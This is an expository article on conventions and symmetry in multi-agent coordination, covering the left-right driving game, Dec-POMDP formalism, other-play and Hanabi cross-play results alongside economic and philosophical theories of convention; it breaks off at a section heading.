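# Symmetry and convention in multi-agent coordination: left-right conventions, flipped training partners and measures of symmetry dependence

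## The driving game, policies and symmetries

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting several agents, such as people, robots or computer programs, to act in ways that fit together when each chooses on its own. Many tasks have more than one good joint solution, and the hard part is settling on the same one. A convention is a shared way of acting that works because others follow it, though another way would have worked as well. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes a convention as a feature of joint behaviour that is all two agents need to know to coordinate. Its example is the rule that all cars drive on the right, which prevents collisions even when no driver knows where the others are going.

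Programs that learn by trial and error pick up conventions from the partners they practise with. They have trouble coordinating with partners who picked up different conventions, which even a very small game can show.

Two drivers approach each other on a road without markings. Each chooses left or right, as seen from their own seat, and neither can signal to the other. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and the pair earns 1. Otherwise, they meet head-on and the pair earns 0.

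| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

The game has two perfect solutions: both drivers keep left, or both keep right. The two have the same payoff, and which one a country uses depends on its history. If the first driver keeps left with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

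A learner that practises only with drivers who keep right faces q = 0, so its score is 1 − p and practice drives p down to 0. If it then moves to a place where everyone keeps left, q = 1 and its score is p, which is still 0. It had a perfect record in training but now fails at every encounter, although the new population is the mirror image of the old one. A driver who chooses sides by tossing a coin (p = ½) scores ½ against any partner, which is worse than the learner among drivers who keep right and better among those who keep left. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs et al., 2024) starts from this case and proposes flipping the conventions of the training partners.

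### Policies, teams and scores

Drivers who meet only once cannot learn about each other, so suppose the same two cars meet twice, with up to 1 point at each meeting, and each driver remembers which side the other car took the first time. An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far, for instance "kept right, saw the other car keep left". A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|τ) of each action a after each history τ. One policy is "always keep right". Another, which we call the copier, is "keep right at first, then do what the other car did".

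Among right-hand drivers, both policies earn the full 2 points. Among left-hand drivers, "always keep right" earns 0 and the copier earns 1. But practice among right-hand drivers gives a learner no reason to prefer the copier, because the two policies differ only after seeing a car on the left, which never happens during that practice. How the learner would respond to such a car therefore depends on incidental details of how it learned. Much of the failure to generalise occurs because training never tests the behaviour that new partners will require.

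The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of agents, a set of states, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function T(s′|s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents jointly take action a in state s;
- an observation function U(o|s′, a), the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation o;
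- a reward R(s, a), which all the agents share;
- a horizon, meaning the number of steps, and a discount factor γ, which can make later rewards count for less.

"Decentralised" means that each agent acts only on its own history. "Partially observable" means that this history may not determine the true state. A team of two has a joint policy π = (π¹, π²), with one component for each seat, and its expected return J(π¹, π²) is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects. In the two-meeting game, the states record who took which side, each observation is the side the other car took, the horizon is 2 and the discount factor γ is 1.

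Self-play means training agents together or testing them with their training partners. In training, one learning process controls every seat and adjusts the joint policy to raise J. On the road, each training run produces a team that never crashes, but the side the team drives on varies by chance from run to run. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe robots that learn in this way to swerve left or right. When robots from independent runs share a road, they crash half the time.

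Cross-play is the test that exposes this. It puts together agents from separate training runs. For two players, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score of joint policies π₁ and π₂ as

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

In the first term, a member of team 1 plays in the first seat and a member of team 2 in the second. In the second term, team 2 fills the first seat and team 1 the second. Averaging the two terms matters in games where the seats differ, as when one player moves first. A left-driving team and a right-driving team get 0 from both terms. Researchers often arrange the scores of many runs in a grid called the cross-play matrix, with self-play on the diagonal. For the one-meeting game, every diagonal entry is 1, and if half the runs settled on each side, the average between independent runs is about ½. The zero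 point is arbitrary. Muglich and colleagues use a version in which a mismatch scores −1, so the same average is about 0.

The last of the basic notions is the best response, the policy that earns most against a given partner or population of partners. For a population P,

BR(P) = argmax over π of E[ J(π, π′) ], with π′ drawn uniformly from P

Sriraman and colleagues write it this way, and Hammond and colleagues use the same idea but also average over the seats that the newcomer might take. Against a population in which a share q keeps left, the best response at a single meeting is to keep to the majority's side, which scores the larger of q and 1 − q on average. If there are two meetings and the population is an even mix of drivers who always keep left and drivers who always keep right, the copier is a best response. It earns ½ on average at the first meeting and 1 at the second. A driver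 who knew the partner's side in advance would earn 2, half a point more than the copier, which has to learn the side at the first meeting.

### What a symmetry is

So far "mirror image" has been a figure of speech. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave it the exact form that later work on conventions uses. A symmetry φ consists of three bijections, one on states, one on actions and one on observations. A bijection sends each element to exactly one element and leaves none out, so it relabels things without merging or losing any. To count as a symmetry of the task, the relabelling must preserve transitions, observations and rewards:

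T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a)

U(φ(o) | φ(s′), φ(a)) = U(o | s′, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also requires each starting state to be as likely as its relabelled counterpart. The set of all symmetries of a task, Φ, always contains the identity, which changes nothing. Carrying out two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, and so does undoing one.

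A symmetry relabels a history by relabelling each observation and action in it. It then acts on policies through the formula

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

The formula above means that φ(π) takes the relabelled action after the relabelled history with the same probability that π takes the original action after the original history. Hammond and colleagues print φ⁻¹(a), the inverse relabelling, where this formula has φ(a). The two are the same for the left-right flip, because flipping twice restores the original. They differ for a relabelling that sends red to green, green to blue and blue to red, and there only the formula above relabels actions and histories in the same direction.

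Here is what the flip does to the two-meeting game.

| Part of the game | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Action | keep left | keep right |
| Observation | the other car kept left | the other car kept right |
| State | first car on its left, second on its right | first car on its right, second on its left |
| History | kept right, saw left | kept left, saw right |
| Policy | always keep right | always keep left |
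| Policy | keep right, then copy | keep left, then copy |
| Policy | toss a coin, then copy | toss a coin, then copy |

The flip meets all three conditions. Two cars on matching sides are still on matching sides after the flip, so they still earn 1. Each driver also still sees where the other went. For this game, Φ has two members, the identity and the flip.

A policy is symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every φ in Φ, and otherwise it is symmetry-breaking. The policy in the last row of the table, tossing a coin and then copying, is equivariant, while the two above it are symmetry-breaking. "Always keep right" breaks the symmetry at both meetings. The copier breaks it only with its opening move, because the flip does not change how it reacts to the other car.

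Relabelling a whole team does not change its score. Every course of events under the old joint policy has a relabelled counterpart under the new one, with the same probability and the same reward, so J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)) = J(π¹, π²). This equality can fail when φ relabels only one member. A right-hand driver earns 1 per meeting with another right-hand driver and 0 with a flipped one. Muglich and colleagues say that a joint policy *incompatibly* breaks a symmetry when the team scores less with its relabelled version than with itself, or J(π) > XP(π, φ(π)). This condition is narrower than φ(π) ≠ π. For example, a driver's habit of resting the left arm on the window also changes under the flip, but that change does not lower the score.

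The copier does badly on this test. When a copier that opens on the right is paired with one that opens on the left, they clash, each copies the other's move, and they clash again, scoring 0 points out of 2. Skill at adapting to fixed partners does not carry over to partners that are also adapting.

In the two-sided game an equivariant policy has little to offer. At a single meeting it must give left and right equal probability, which earns ½, no more than the average cross-play score of self-play teams. It pays once the game contains an option that needs no convention. Forkel and colleagues give a game with three actions, in which the third can stand for stopping to let the other car by:

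| | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Stop** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Drivers trained in self-play learn to both choose left or both choose right, which scores 2 points. Pairing a driver from a left team with one from a right team scores −2, and the average cross-play score in a large population with both kinds is 0. Two drivers who always stop score 1, even if they come from different training runs. The flip swaps left and right but leaves "stop" unchanged, so always stopping is equivariant. It scores one point less than either convention in self-play and one point more in average cross-play.

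Conventions about the meaning of signals have the same structure. In another game that Forkel and colleagues work through, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can send "on" or "off" without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or bail out for 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one, and he can also bail out for 1. One symmetry exchanges cat and dog in everything the players see and guess, but leaves "on" and "off" unchanged. It turns the code "on means cat" into "on means dog". A pair scores 10 if both players use the same code and −10 if they use different ones. In the best equivariant solution, Alice always shows Bob the pet, for a total of 7 points. This symmetry acts mainly on observations, so the definition has to cover more than actions.

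### Who the partner is

Coordinating with a stranger can mean two different problems, depending on the stranger.

In zero-shot coordination, the partner is a separately trained agent built for the same purpose. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers, such as competing makers of self-driving cars, who may agree on a learning method but not on anything their agents learn. Each designer trains an agent alone, without data on the others' behaviour, and the agents first meet at test time. Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, is self-play in which a random symmetry relabels the partner's policy in each episode.

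In ad hoc teamwork, the partner already has its own policy, which may not suit the newcomer. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, trace the formal challenge to Peter Stone and colleagues, who asked for an agent that could collaborate efficiently and robustly with "previously unknown teammates". The survey lists three assumptions: the agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the learner cannot change its teammates' policies, and all agents share a common objective. Treutlein and colleagues describe the task as finding a best response to a distribution of team members, who may themselves be poor at coordinating with strangers.

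In the game with the stop option, the right behaviour can differ between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. Suppose a newcomer joins a fixed population in which a share q of drivers keeps left and the rest keep right. Keeping left earns 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 on average, which beats the 1 point for stopping when q exceeds ¾. The ad hoc teammate should therefore follow a strong local custom. Two zero-shot designers have no local custom to follow. Each knows that the other could equally well have chosen either side, so both do best to build cars that stop.

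Usage in the literature is looser than this. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *CooT* (2025), which trains a model to adapt to partners from records of earlier play, reserves "zero-shot" for agents that do not adjust during the interaction. That fits poorly with Treutlein and colleagues' remark that in many settings the best zero-shot policies set up a convention within the episode. Ad hoc tests also vary in how much the newcomer learns in advance. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) recommend letting it watch ten games that its future teammates play among themselves. For conventions, the important difference is still the partner, because an agent that avoids every arbitrary choice can be ideal in zero-shot coordination but a poor teammate in ad hoc teamwork.

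### Hanabi

Most experiments on these questions use Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that Bard and colleagues proposed as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white). Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. Players hold five cards each, or four when there are four or five players, and they see every hand but their own.

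On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank to a teammate and points out all the cards in that teammate's hand that match. This uses up one of the team's information tokens, of which it has eight at the start.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player puts down a card, perhaps without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour, it joins the stack, and a completed stack also returns a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

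The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has taken a last turn. Each card in a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams use conventions to make a hint convey more than its literal content. In an example from Muglich and colleagues, one team might use a blue hint to signal "play", and another team a red one.

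The two codes are equally good because the colours are interchangeable. Every colour has the same ten cards, and a shuffled deck is as likely as the same deck with its colours swapped. A card can be played if it comes next in its own colour's stack, whichever colour that is. Swapping red and blue throughout the cards, the stacks, the colour hints and what the players see therefore leaves the transitions, observations and rewards unchanged. Plays, discards and rank hints need no relabelling. Ranks are not interchangeable, because some have more copies than others and their order is fixed. The five colours can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways, counting the one that changes nothing. Hu and colleagues use these rearrangements as their symmetries, with the proviso that players have no side information about the colours.

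A policy can have fewer than 120 different versions. One that singles out one colour and treats the other four alike has five, while one that gives every colour its own meaning has all 120. An equivariant policy has only one version, but it can still use colour hints. For example, "play the card that the colour hint points to" is equivariant. The rule "any colour hint means play your oldest card" is arbitrary, but it is also equivariant because it treats all colours the same.

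Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because researchers disagree about how to score teams that lose all their lives. Under the published rules, such a team scores 0. Bard and colleagues follow those rules but note that much of the earlier research counted the cards played up to that point. Hammond and colleagues also give these teams 0, as does the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a benchmark for play with human-like partners. Hu and colleagues let the players keep their points in games with humans, which they think is fairer to partners who have never met. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls the two systems "strict" and "partial" and records both for its games between AI agents. The choice can change a result greatly. In Hu and colleagues' trial with 20 human players, a bot trained by ordinary self-play averaged 9.15 points, although 85% of its games ended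 with the last life lost. Under strict scoring, its average would have been at most 3.75.

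## How drivers come to share a side

Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so the payoffs alone give them no reason to choose one side over the other. Yet on real roads, nearly everyone in a country drives on the same side. Since the 1960s, economists and philosophers have tried to explain how people come to share a side, drawing on shared associations, mutual expectations, precedent and luck.

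### Options that stand out

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot talk to each other often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. A couple who lose each other in a department store will each think of some obvious place to wait. When Schelling asked people how they would meet a partner in New York City without planning it, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. In an example from Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, two people win a reward if they name the same positive integer, and typically both say 1.

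The payoffs alone cannot explain this. Every integer earns the same reward if both people name it, so swapping 1 and 7 is a symmetry of the game. But the players also know that 1 is the smallest positive integer, which the payoffs don't reflect. Focal points break ties using this kind of knowledge, and they work only if both players find the same thing obvious. Little distinguishes "left" from "right" in this way, since neither side is the smallest or the first. For most drivers, one side stands out only because people already drive on it.

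The philosopher David Lewis made expectations of this kind the core of a definition in *Convention* (1969). Lewis was answering an argument by W. V. Quine and others that language cannot be conventional, because conventions are agreements and people need language to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis replied that people can stumble into a convention without agreeing on anything, and that it can last simply because everyone is better off if it does. Smit quotes the definition. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if these conditions hold, and if everyone knows that they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on:

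1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each of them expects the others to follow it.
3. Their preferences about how people's actions might combine are roughly alike.
4. Each wants the whole population to follow R, provided that no more than one person fails to.
5. There is an alternative R′, incompatible with R, which each would want the whole population to follow if no more than one person failed to.

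Lewis later loosened the conditions to allow for exceptions. Driving on the right meets all five conditions, with driving on the left as R′. The last condition rules out habits that have no such alternative. Everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but these are not conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The fourth condition rules out always stopping in the game with the stop option. If all the other drivers stop, the score is the same whether or not the last one does, so nobody has a reason to care what that driver does.

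Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention more briefly as "an equilibrium that everyone expects" in interactions that have more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Both definitions describe a convention that already exists, without explaining how people come to expect it when there is no history and no option stands out.

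### Matching by chance, then repeating

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied that case for two players who meet repeatedly. The players want the same thing but have no common labels for their actions. Ballard and Boosey give an example in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*. Two divisions of a company each have two procedures, and each procedure works with only one of the other division's. Neither division knows enough about the other's work to tell which procedures match. Telling both to "use the first procedure" would be useless, because the divisions do not share a meaning of "first".

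Without common labels, players cannot carry out many joint plans. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, explain that a player must treat alike any actions that nothing yet distinguishes, and that players whose positions nothing distinguishes must follow the same strategy. Haller and Crawford call plans that meet both conditions "attainable" and look for the one with the highest payoff. In terms of symmetry, an attainable plan is equivariant and also stays unchanged when the players are swapped.

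When each player has two actions, neither can tell their own actions apart in the first round, so they choose each action with probability ½. They match with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = ½. After a match, both players know a pair of actions that fit and can repeat it from then on.

After a mismatch, each player can tell the two actions apart, as "the one I just took" and "the other one". This helps less than it might seem to, because the players are still in identical positions and have to use the same rule. If both stay, they mismatch again, and if both switch, they also mismatch again. They match only if exactly one of them switches. If each switches with probability s, the chance of this is

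2s(1 − s)

which is largest at s = ½, where it equals ½. The best they can do is toss a coin again.

The chance of a match is therefore ½ in every round until the first success. If E is the expected number of rounds, then E = 1 + ½E, because the players always need one round and half the time have to start again. This gives E = 2. A match is never guaranteed within a fixed number of rounds, but the chance of ten straight failures is only 1 in 1,024. If each match gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is γ, the pair's expected discounted reward is 1/(2 − γ) of what it would have been with a side agreed in advance, or about 91% for γ = 0.9.

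The same rule does better than copying in the two-meeting driving game. Two drivers who toss a coin at the first meeting and copy each other at the second average 1, because after a clash both switch (s = 1) and clash again. If they repeat after a match but toss again after a clash, they average ½ · 2 + ½ · ½ = 1.25.

A third option makes the problem easier. If the players fail to match in the first round, they have tried two different options, and only one is left. Both can identify that option and choose it in the second round, so they are sure to match then. The expected number of rounds is ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · 2 = 1⅔. Haller and Crawford found this rule. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) worked out the optimum for every number of options, for two players who stop at their first match.

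| Options | Lowest expected number of rounds | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | no guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | no guarantee possible |

With more options, the expected time rises towards 3 rounds but never reaches it. Kuusisto and Rönnholm's everyday example of the two-option game is the "pavement tango", in which two people trying to pass each other keep stepping to the same side.

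Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) show that comparing strategies two at a time, as Haller and Crawford do, is not enough to define symmetry outside games of pure matching. The comparison has to cover the whole game, and one cannot determine which strategies are symmetric without also determining which players are.

Goyal and Janssen have a more basic objection. After two players match in the two-action game, it is optimal for both to repeat their actions, but it is also optimal for them to alternate in step between the two matching pairs. If one repeats and the other alternates, they will clash. To stay coordinated, they must already share a rule for what to do after a success, and that rule is itself a convention. They cannot learn this rule from past play, because any finite run of matches is consistent with many different continuations.

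Even "do the same as last time" can mean two things. Suppose two drivers going opposite ways on a north-south road pass safely, each keeping right. On the return trip, the driver now heading south keeps right again, which puts that car on the west side. The driver now heading north thinks in compass directions and uses the west side again, as before. They collide, and by each driver's reading of the rule, the other one changed.

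Careful statistical learning does not remove the difficulty. Goyal and Janssen discuss Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's proof that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule end up predicting each other correctly, provided each player's initial beliefs allow for what the other will actually do. A driver might be sure that the other car will sooner or later move to the left for good, and always put the chance of its doing so next time at two in three. This driver therefore keeps left. If the other car always keeps right, the two never match, and no evidence corrects the belief, because the driver never considered it possible that the other car would always keep right. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some convention has to exist before people can learn another one rationally.

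I find no fault in that argument as logic, but it matters less in practice than it might.

 

In Ballard and Boosey's experiment, players could set an explicit probability of switching. They set it very close to zero on average once they knew they had coordinated. When they knew they had not, most randomised at rates close to the theory's predictions, and they switched less when switching cost more. A minority kept randomising after a success, but fewer did so with experience. People do less well as the task gets harder. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found optimal learning only when the experimenters limited both the mental effort and the information involved, and players did not always use the best strategy even when there was only one.

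### A population with a short memory

Drivers on a road rarely meet the same car twice, so the rest learn very little from a match between two of them. H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) models this case. In each period, players are drawn at random from a large population. Each looks at a sample of what others did recently and chooses the best reply, which in the driving game is the side that most drivers in the sample took. Players occasionally make mistakes.

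The lecture chapter *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011) describes a version of this process small enough to calculate. Two drivers meet in each period, and everyone remembers only the four choices made in the last two meetings. Drivers follow the majority of those choices, or toss a coin if they are evenly split. With probability ε, a driver instead picks a side at random.

If ε is zero, the population soon reaches a state in which all four remembered choices are the same, and it never leaves. If it starts with one left and one right in each remembered meeting, it is equally likely to settle on either side.

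If ε is above zero, no convention is permanent, but a lone mistake does no harm. It makes one choice in four, the majority stands, and two periods later everyone has forgotten it. To threaten the convention, two mistakes must fall close enough together to split the memory evenly. They can do so in two ways:

- Both drivers err in the same meeting, with probability ε²/4. The other side then takes over 80% of the time.
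- One driver errs in each of two successive meetings, with probability of about ε². The other side then takes over half the time.

The chance of a switch in any period is therefore about 0.8 · ε²/4 + 0.5 · ε² = 0.7ε². For ε = 0.0001, that is 7 in a billion, or one switch in roughly 140 million periods. This is consistent with the chapter's own computation, in which a population that starts on the left has a 99.29% chance of being entirely on the left after a million periods and a 0.69% chance of being entirely on the right. After a trillion periods, the two chances are equal, so the symmetry of the game does return, but far too late to matter to any driver. Larger samples make switches even rarer, because more mistakes must coincide before anyone sees a majority for the other side.

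If one side has a small advantage and mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time on that side in the long run. Suppose that matching on the right earns 1 + b and matching on the left still earns 1. If a share p of the sample keeps right, then right is the better choice when p(1 + b) > 1 − p, or p > 1/(2 + b). With b = 1, drivers switch from left to right once more than a third of the sample keeps right, but they switch back only once more than two thirds keeps left. A population that starts on the left can still stay there for a very long time.

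### Real roads

The model predicts that nearly all drivers within a society will keep to the same side and that societies will differ in which side they use. Roads fit both predictions. If societies were independent and the sides equally good, about half of them should keep left. But only about a third of the world's people live where traffic keeps left, mostly in Britain, Ireland, Japan, South Asia, Australasia and parts of South-East Asia and of eastern and southern Africa. Mainland Europe keeps right throughout. Countries' choices have not been independent, because empires, shared borders and trade in cars have linked them.

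Those ties can give one side an advantage like b in the calculation above. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although its land neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Swedish voters had rejected a change by a large majority in a 1955 referendum, but the government made it anyway. Samoa switched from right to left on 7 September 2009, largely so that people could import cheaper used cars from Australia and New Zealand.

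Both countries changed sides on a public date, which changed what all drivers expected of one another at the same moment. On Lewis's account, such expectations hold a convention in place. In Young's model, by contrast, drivers look only at the past, so a population can leave a convention only after enough people have broken it by mistake.

Swedish road deaths fell in the year of the switch and returned to near their earlier level within about two years. The fall is weak evidence that one side is safer than the other, because drivers were more cautious and speed limits were temporarily lower. The return to the earlier level is what we would expect if the two sides are about equally safe once everybody is used to them.

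Equal payoffs, then, do not make two conventions equally common. A driver who knew only that they were in the home country of a randomly chosen person would pass safely about two times in three by keeping right, compared with one time in two by tossing a coin. In the game with the stop option, a two-thirds majority would still be too small to make keeping right better than stopping. Learning that the country is on the European mainland could reverse that, because keeping right earns the full 2 everywhere there.

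## 2019 to 2021: separately trained agents and other-play

Two drivers trained by self-play settle on a side much as a population does, but faster, and only the two of them share the convention. Suppose each starts out keeping left about half the time, and one keeps left 51% of the time. The other then scores slightly more by keeping left too, which gives the first a stronger incentive to keep left, and soon both always do. The score in the one-meeting game is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the drivers' probabilities of keeping left. Raising p changes this score in proportion to 2q − 1, so any lean away from ½ grows. The direction of the first lean depends on the run's initial random numbers, so the side varies from run to run.

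In Hanabi, the same process fixes what hints mean. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) made it work unusually well. They started from a conflict between exploring and communicating: a learner has to try random moves to find out what works, but random moves make its messages less reliable. Suppose a card is equally likely to be playable or not, and a teammate means to hint if it is and discard if it isn't. If the teammate picks between these two moves at random 20% of the time, it hints with probability 0.9 when the card is playable and 0.1 when it isn't, so a hint makes the card only 90% likely to be playable. If the teammate never explored, a hint would make it certain that the card is playable.

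The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) has each agent choose two moves per turn during training. The agent plays one of them, which may be random. The other is the move it currently rates best, which doesn't affect the game but is given to its teammates as an extra input. At test time the agents stop exploring, so the two moves are the same and the extra input is no longer needed. Over 13 training runs, two-player SAD teams averaged 23.87 points out of 25. The best model, which was also trained to predict hidden features of the game, averaged 24.08.

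These scores are for agents playing with their training partners. Hu and colleagues retrained SAD for their 2020 paper on other-play and got 23.97 in self-play, but only 2.52 when they paired agents from different runs. In one such pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". SAD trains agents to make each move as informative as possible to the partners they train with, and nothing in the training rewards conventions that an outsider could guess.

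Hand-written programs can fail in the same way. SmartBot, one of the rule-based players that Bard and colleagues tested, works out what its cards might be by assuming that everyone else is also running SmartBot. With other partners, it can rule out every possible identity for a card it holds.

### The other-play objective

Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-play changes one term:

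π* = argmax over π of E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

In other-play, the partner still follows the team's policy, but under a random relabelling. A driver from a team that keeps right therefore meets a partner who keeps right half the time and one who keeps left the other half. J_OP(π) is the expected score with these partners.

Relabelling one player at random turns out to be the same as relabelling both independently. The proof uses two properties of symmetries. Relabelling the whole team leaves its score unchanged, and combining every member of Φ with one fixed member gives back each member of Φ exactly once, so a uniform draw stays uniform. Then:

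J_OP(π) = E over φ₂ of J(π¹, φ₂(π²))

= E over φ₁, φ₂ of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²))), because φ₁ relabels the whole team

= E over φ₁, φ₂ of J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)), because φ₁ combined with a uniform φ₂ is still uniform

The policy π_Φ draws a relabelling at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The last line is the score of two players who each follow their part of π_Φ. Other-play therefore rates a policy by how well two strangers would do together if each had learned it under private names for everything. For the policy "always keep right", π_Φ is "toss a coin once, then keep to the chosen side at every meeting".

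Hu and colleagues use this result to argue that designers who cannot consult each other should all choose other-play. They define a learning rule as a procedure that maps a task to a policy. A choice of rules is a meta-equilibrium if no designer can raise the expected score by switching rules alone. If designers share no labels, a rule that can return π is just as likely to return any relabelled version of it, so each designer in effect uses some π_Φ. Other-play finds the π_Φ with the highest score. The designers share the score, so if one could gain by switching alone, the resulting pair would score above the maximum, which is impossible. The argument assumes that only one policy reaches that maximum.

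Training takes little extra work:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a relabelling for each agent independently.
2. Translate everything an agent observes into its own labels. In Hanabi, one agent may see red cards where the other sees blue ones.
3. Let the agent choose a move in its own labels, and translate the move back before the game carries it out.
4. Update the agents with any self-play algorithm.

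A code that depends on names now fails during training, when the agents can still learn to do without it.

### Levers and lanes

In the standard illustration, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, earning 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. When all ten levers give the same reward, no method beats pulling at random, which earns 1/10 on average. Hu and colleagues then lower the reward on one lever to 0.9. The other nine are still interchangeable, so two strangers who choose among them match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both can find it without sharing any labels and earn 0.9. Self-play never settles on it, because a team that trains together can always do better with one of the others. In 30 runs of each method, self-play agents earned 1 point in training and failed with strangers, while other-play agents earned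 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

The driving game without a safe option is like the game with equal levers. If the drivers keep left with probabilities p and q, the other-play score is

½ [ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ] + ½ [ p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ] = ½

whatever p and q are. Other-play has no reason to prefer a coin toss to always keeping right, and a driver trained this way may come out doing either. Relabelling cannot supply a side that the game itself doesn't single out.

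The drivers might also be able to wait at the roadside. If both wait, they lose a little time waving each other through and earn 0.9. If only one waits, the pair earns nothing. Two strangers who each take a side still average ½, so waiting is best under other-play. This would be true for any reward above ½ when both wait.

| Game | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, separately trained partner | Best other-play score |
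|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levers paying 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nine levers paying 1, one paying 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Left or right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left, right, or both wait for 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column gives the maximum, which learners that improve step by step may not reach. If a partner waits with probability p, waiting earns 0.9p and taking a side earns ½(1 − p), so waiting is the better reply only when p is above about 0.36. Drivers who begin by choosing each of the three options a third of the time would therefore learn to wait less at first. The lever game has the same problem, although Hu and colleagues' agents overcame it. The problem doesn't arise if stopping works whatever the other driver does, as in the game where a driver who stops always earns the pair 1 point.

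The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the stranger reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best reply to a population of self-play agents is to pull one of the nine 1-point levers at random. None of those agents ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so a newcomer who pulled it would earn nothing.

### Twelve models per method

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the rearrangements of the five colours as Φ and added other-play to SAD. They trained 12 models for each method, using four network designs with three random starts each. Each pair of models played 10,000 games. Some agents also had the SAD paper's auxiliary task (AUX) of predicting whether each of their cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

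| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points. The auxiliary task, which makes no use of symmetry, raised cross-play scores by 15 points. Hu and colleagues think this task helps by encouraging agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised scores by another 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 when the worst model in each group was left out, so much of its benefit there came from preventing an occasional very bad partner. Later methods, including off-belief learning in 2021 and the entropy-based training of Forkel and colleagues in 2025, have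 exceeded these scores.

Other-play also worked better with simpler networks. The agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly across runs, while those with more complex designs found different strategies. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't discourage this code, but a partner who doesn't know it will misread every colour hint.

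Training with a variety of partners did not remove the problem either. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, with each agent practising with the others in its population. Pairs averaged about 23.4 within a population and about 20 across the two. The cross-population score stayed that high because the agents seldom gave colour hints, which meant different things in the two populations.

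### Twenty people

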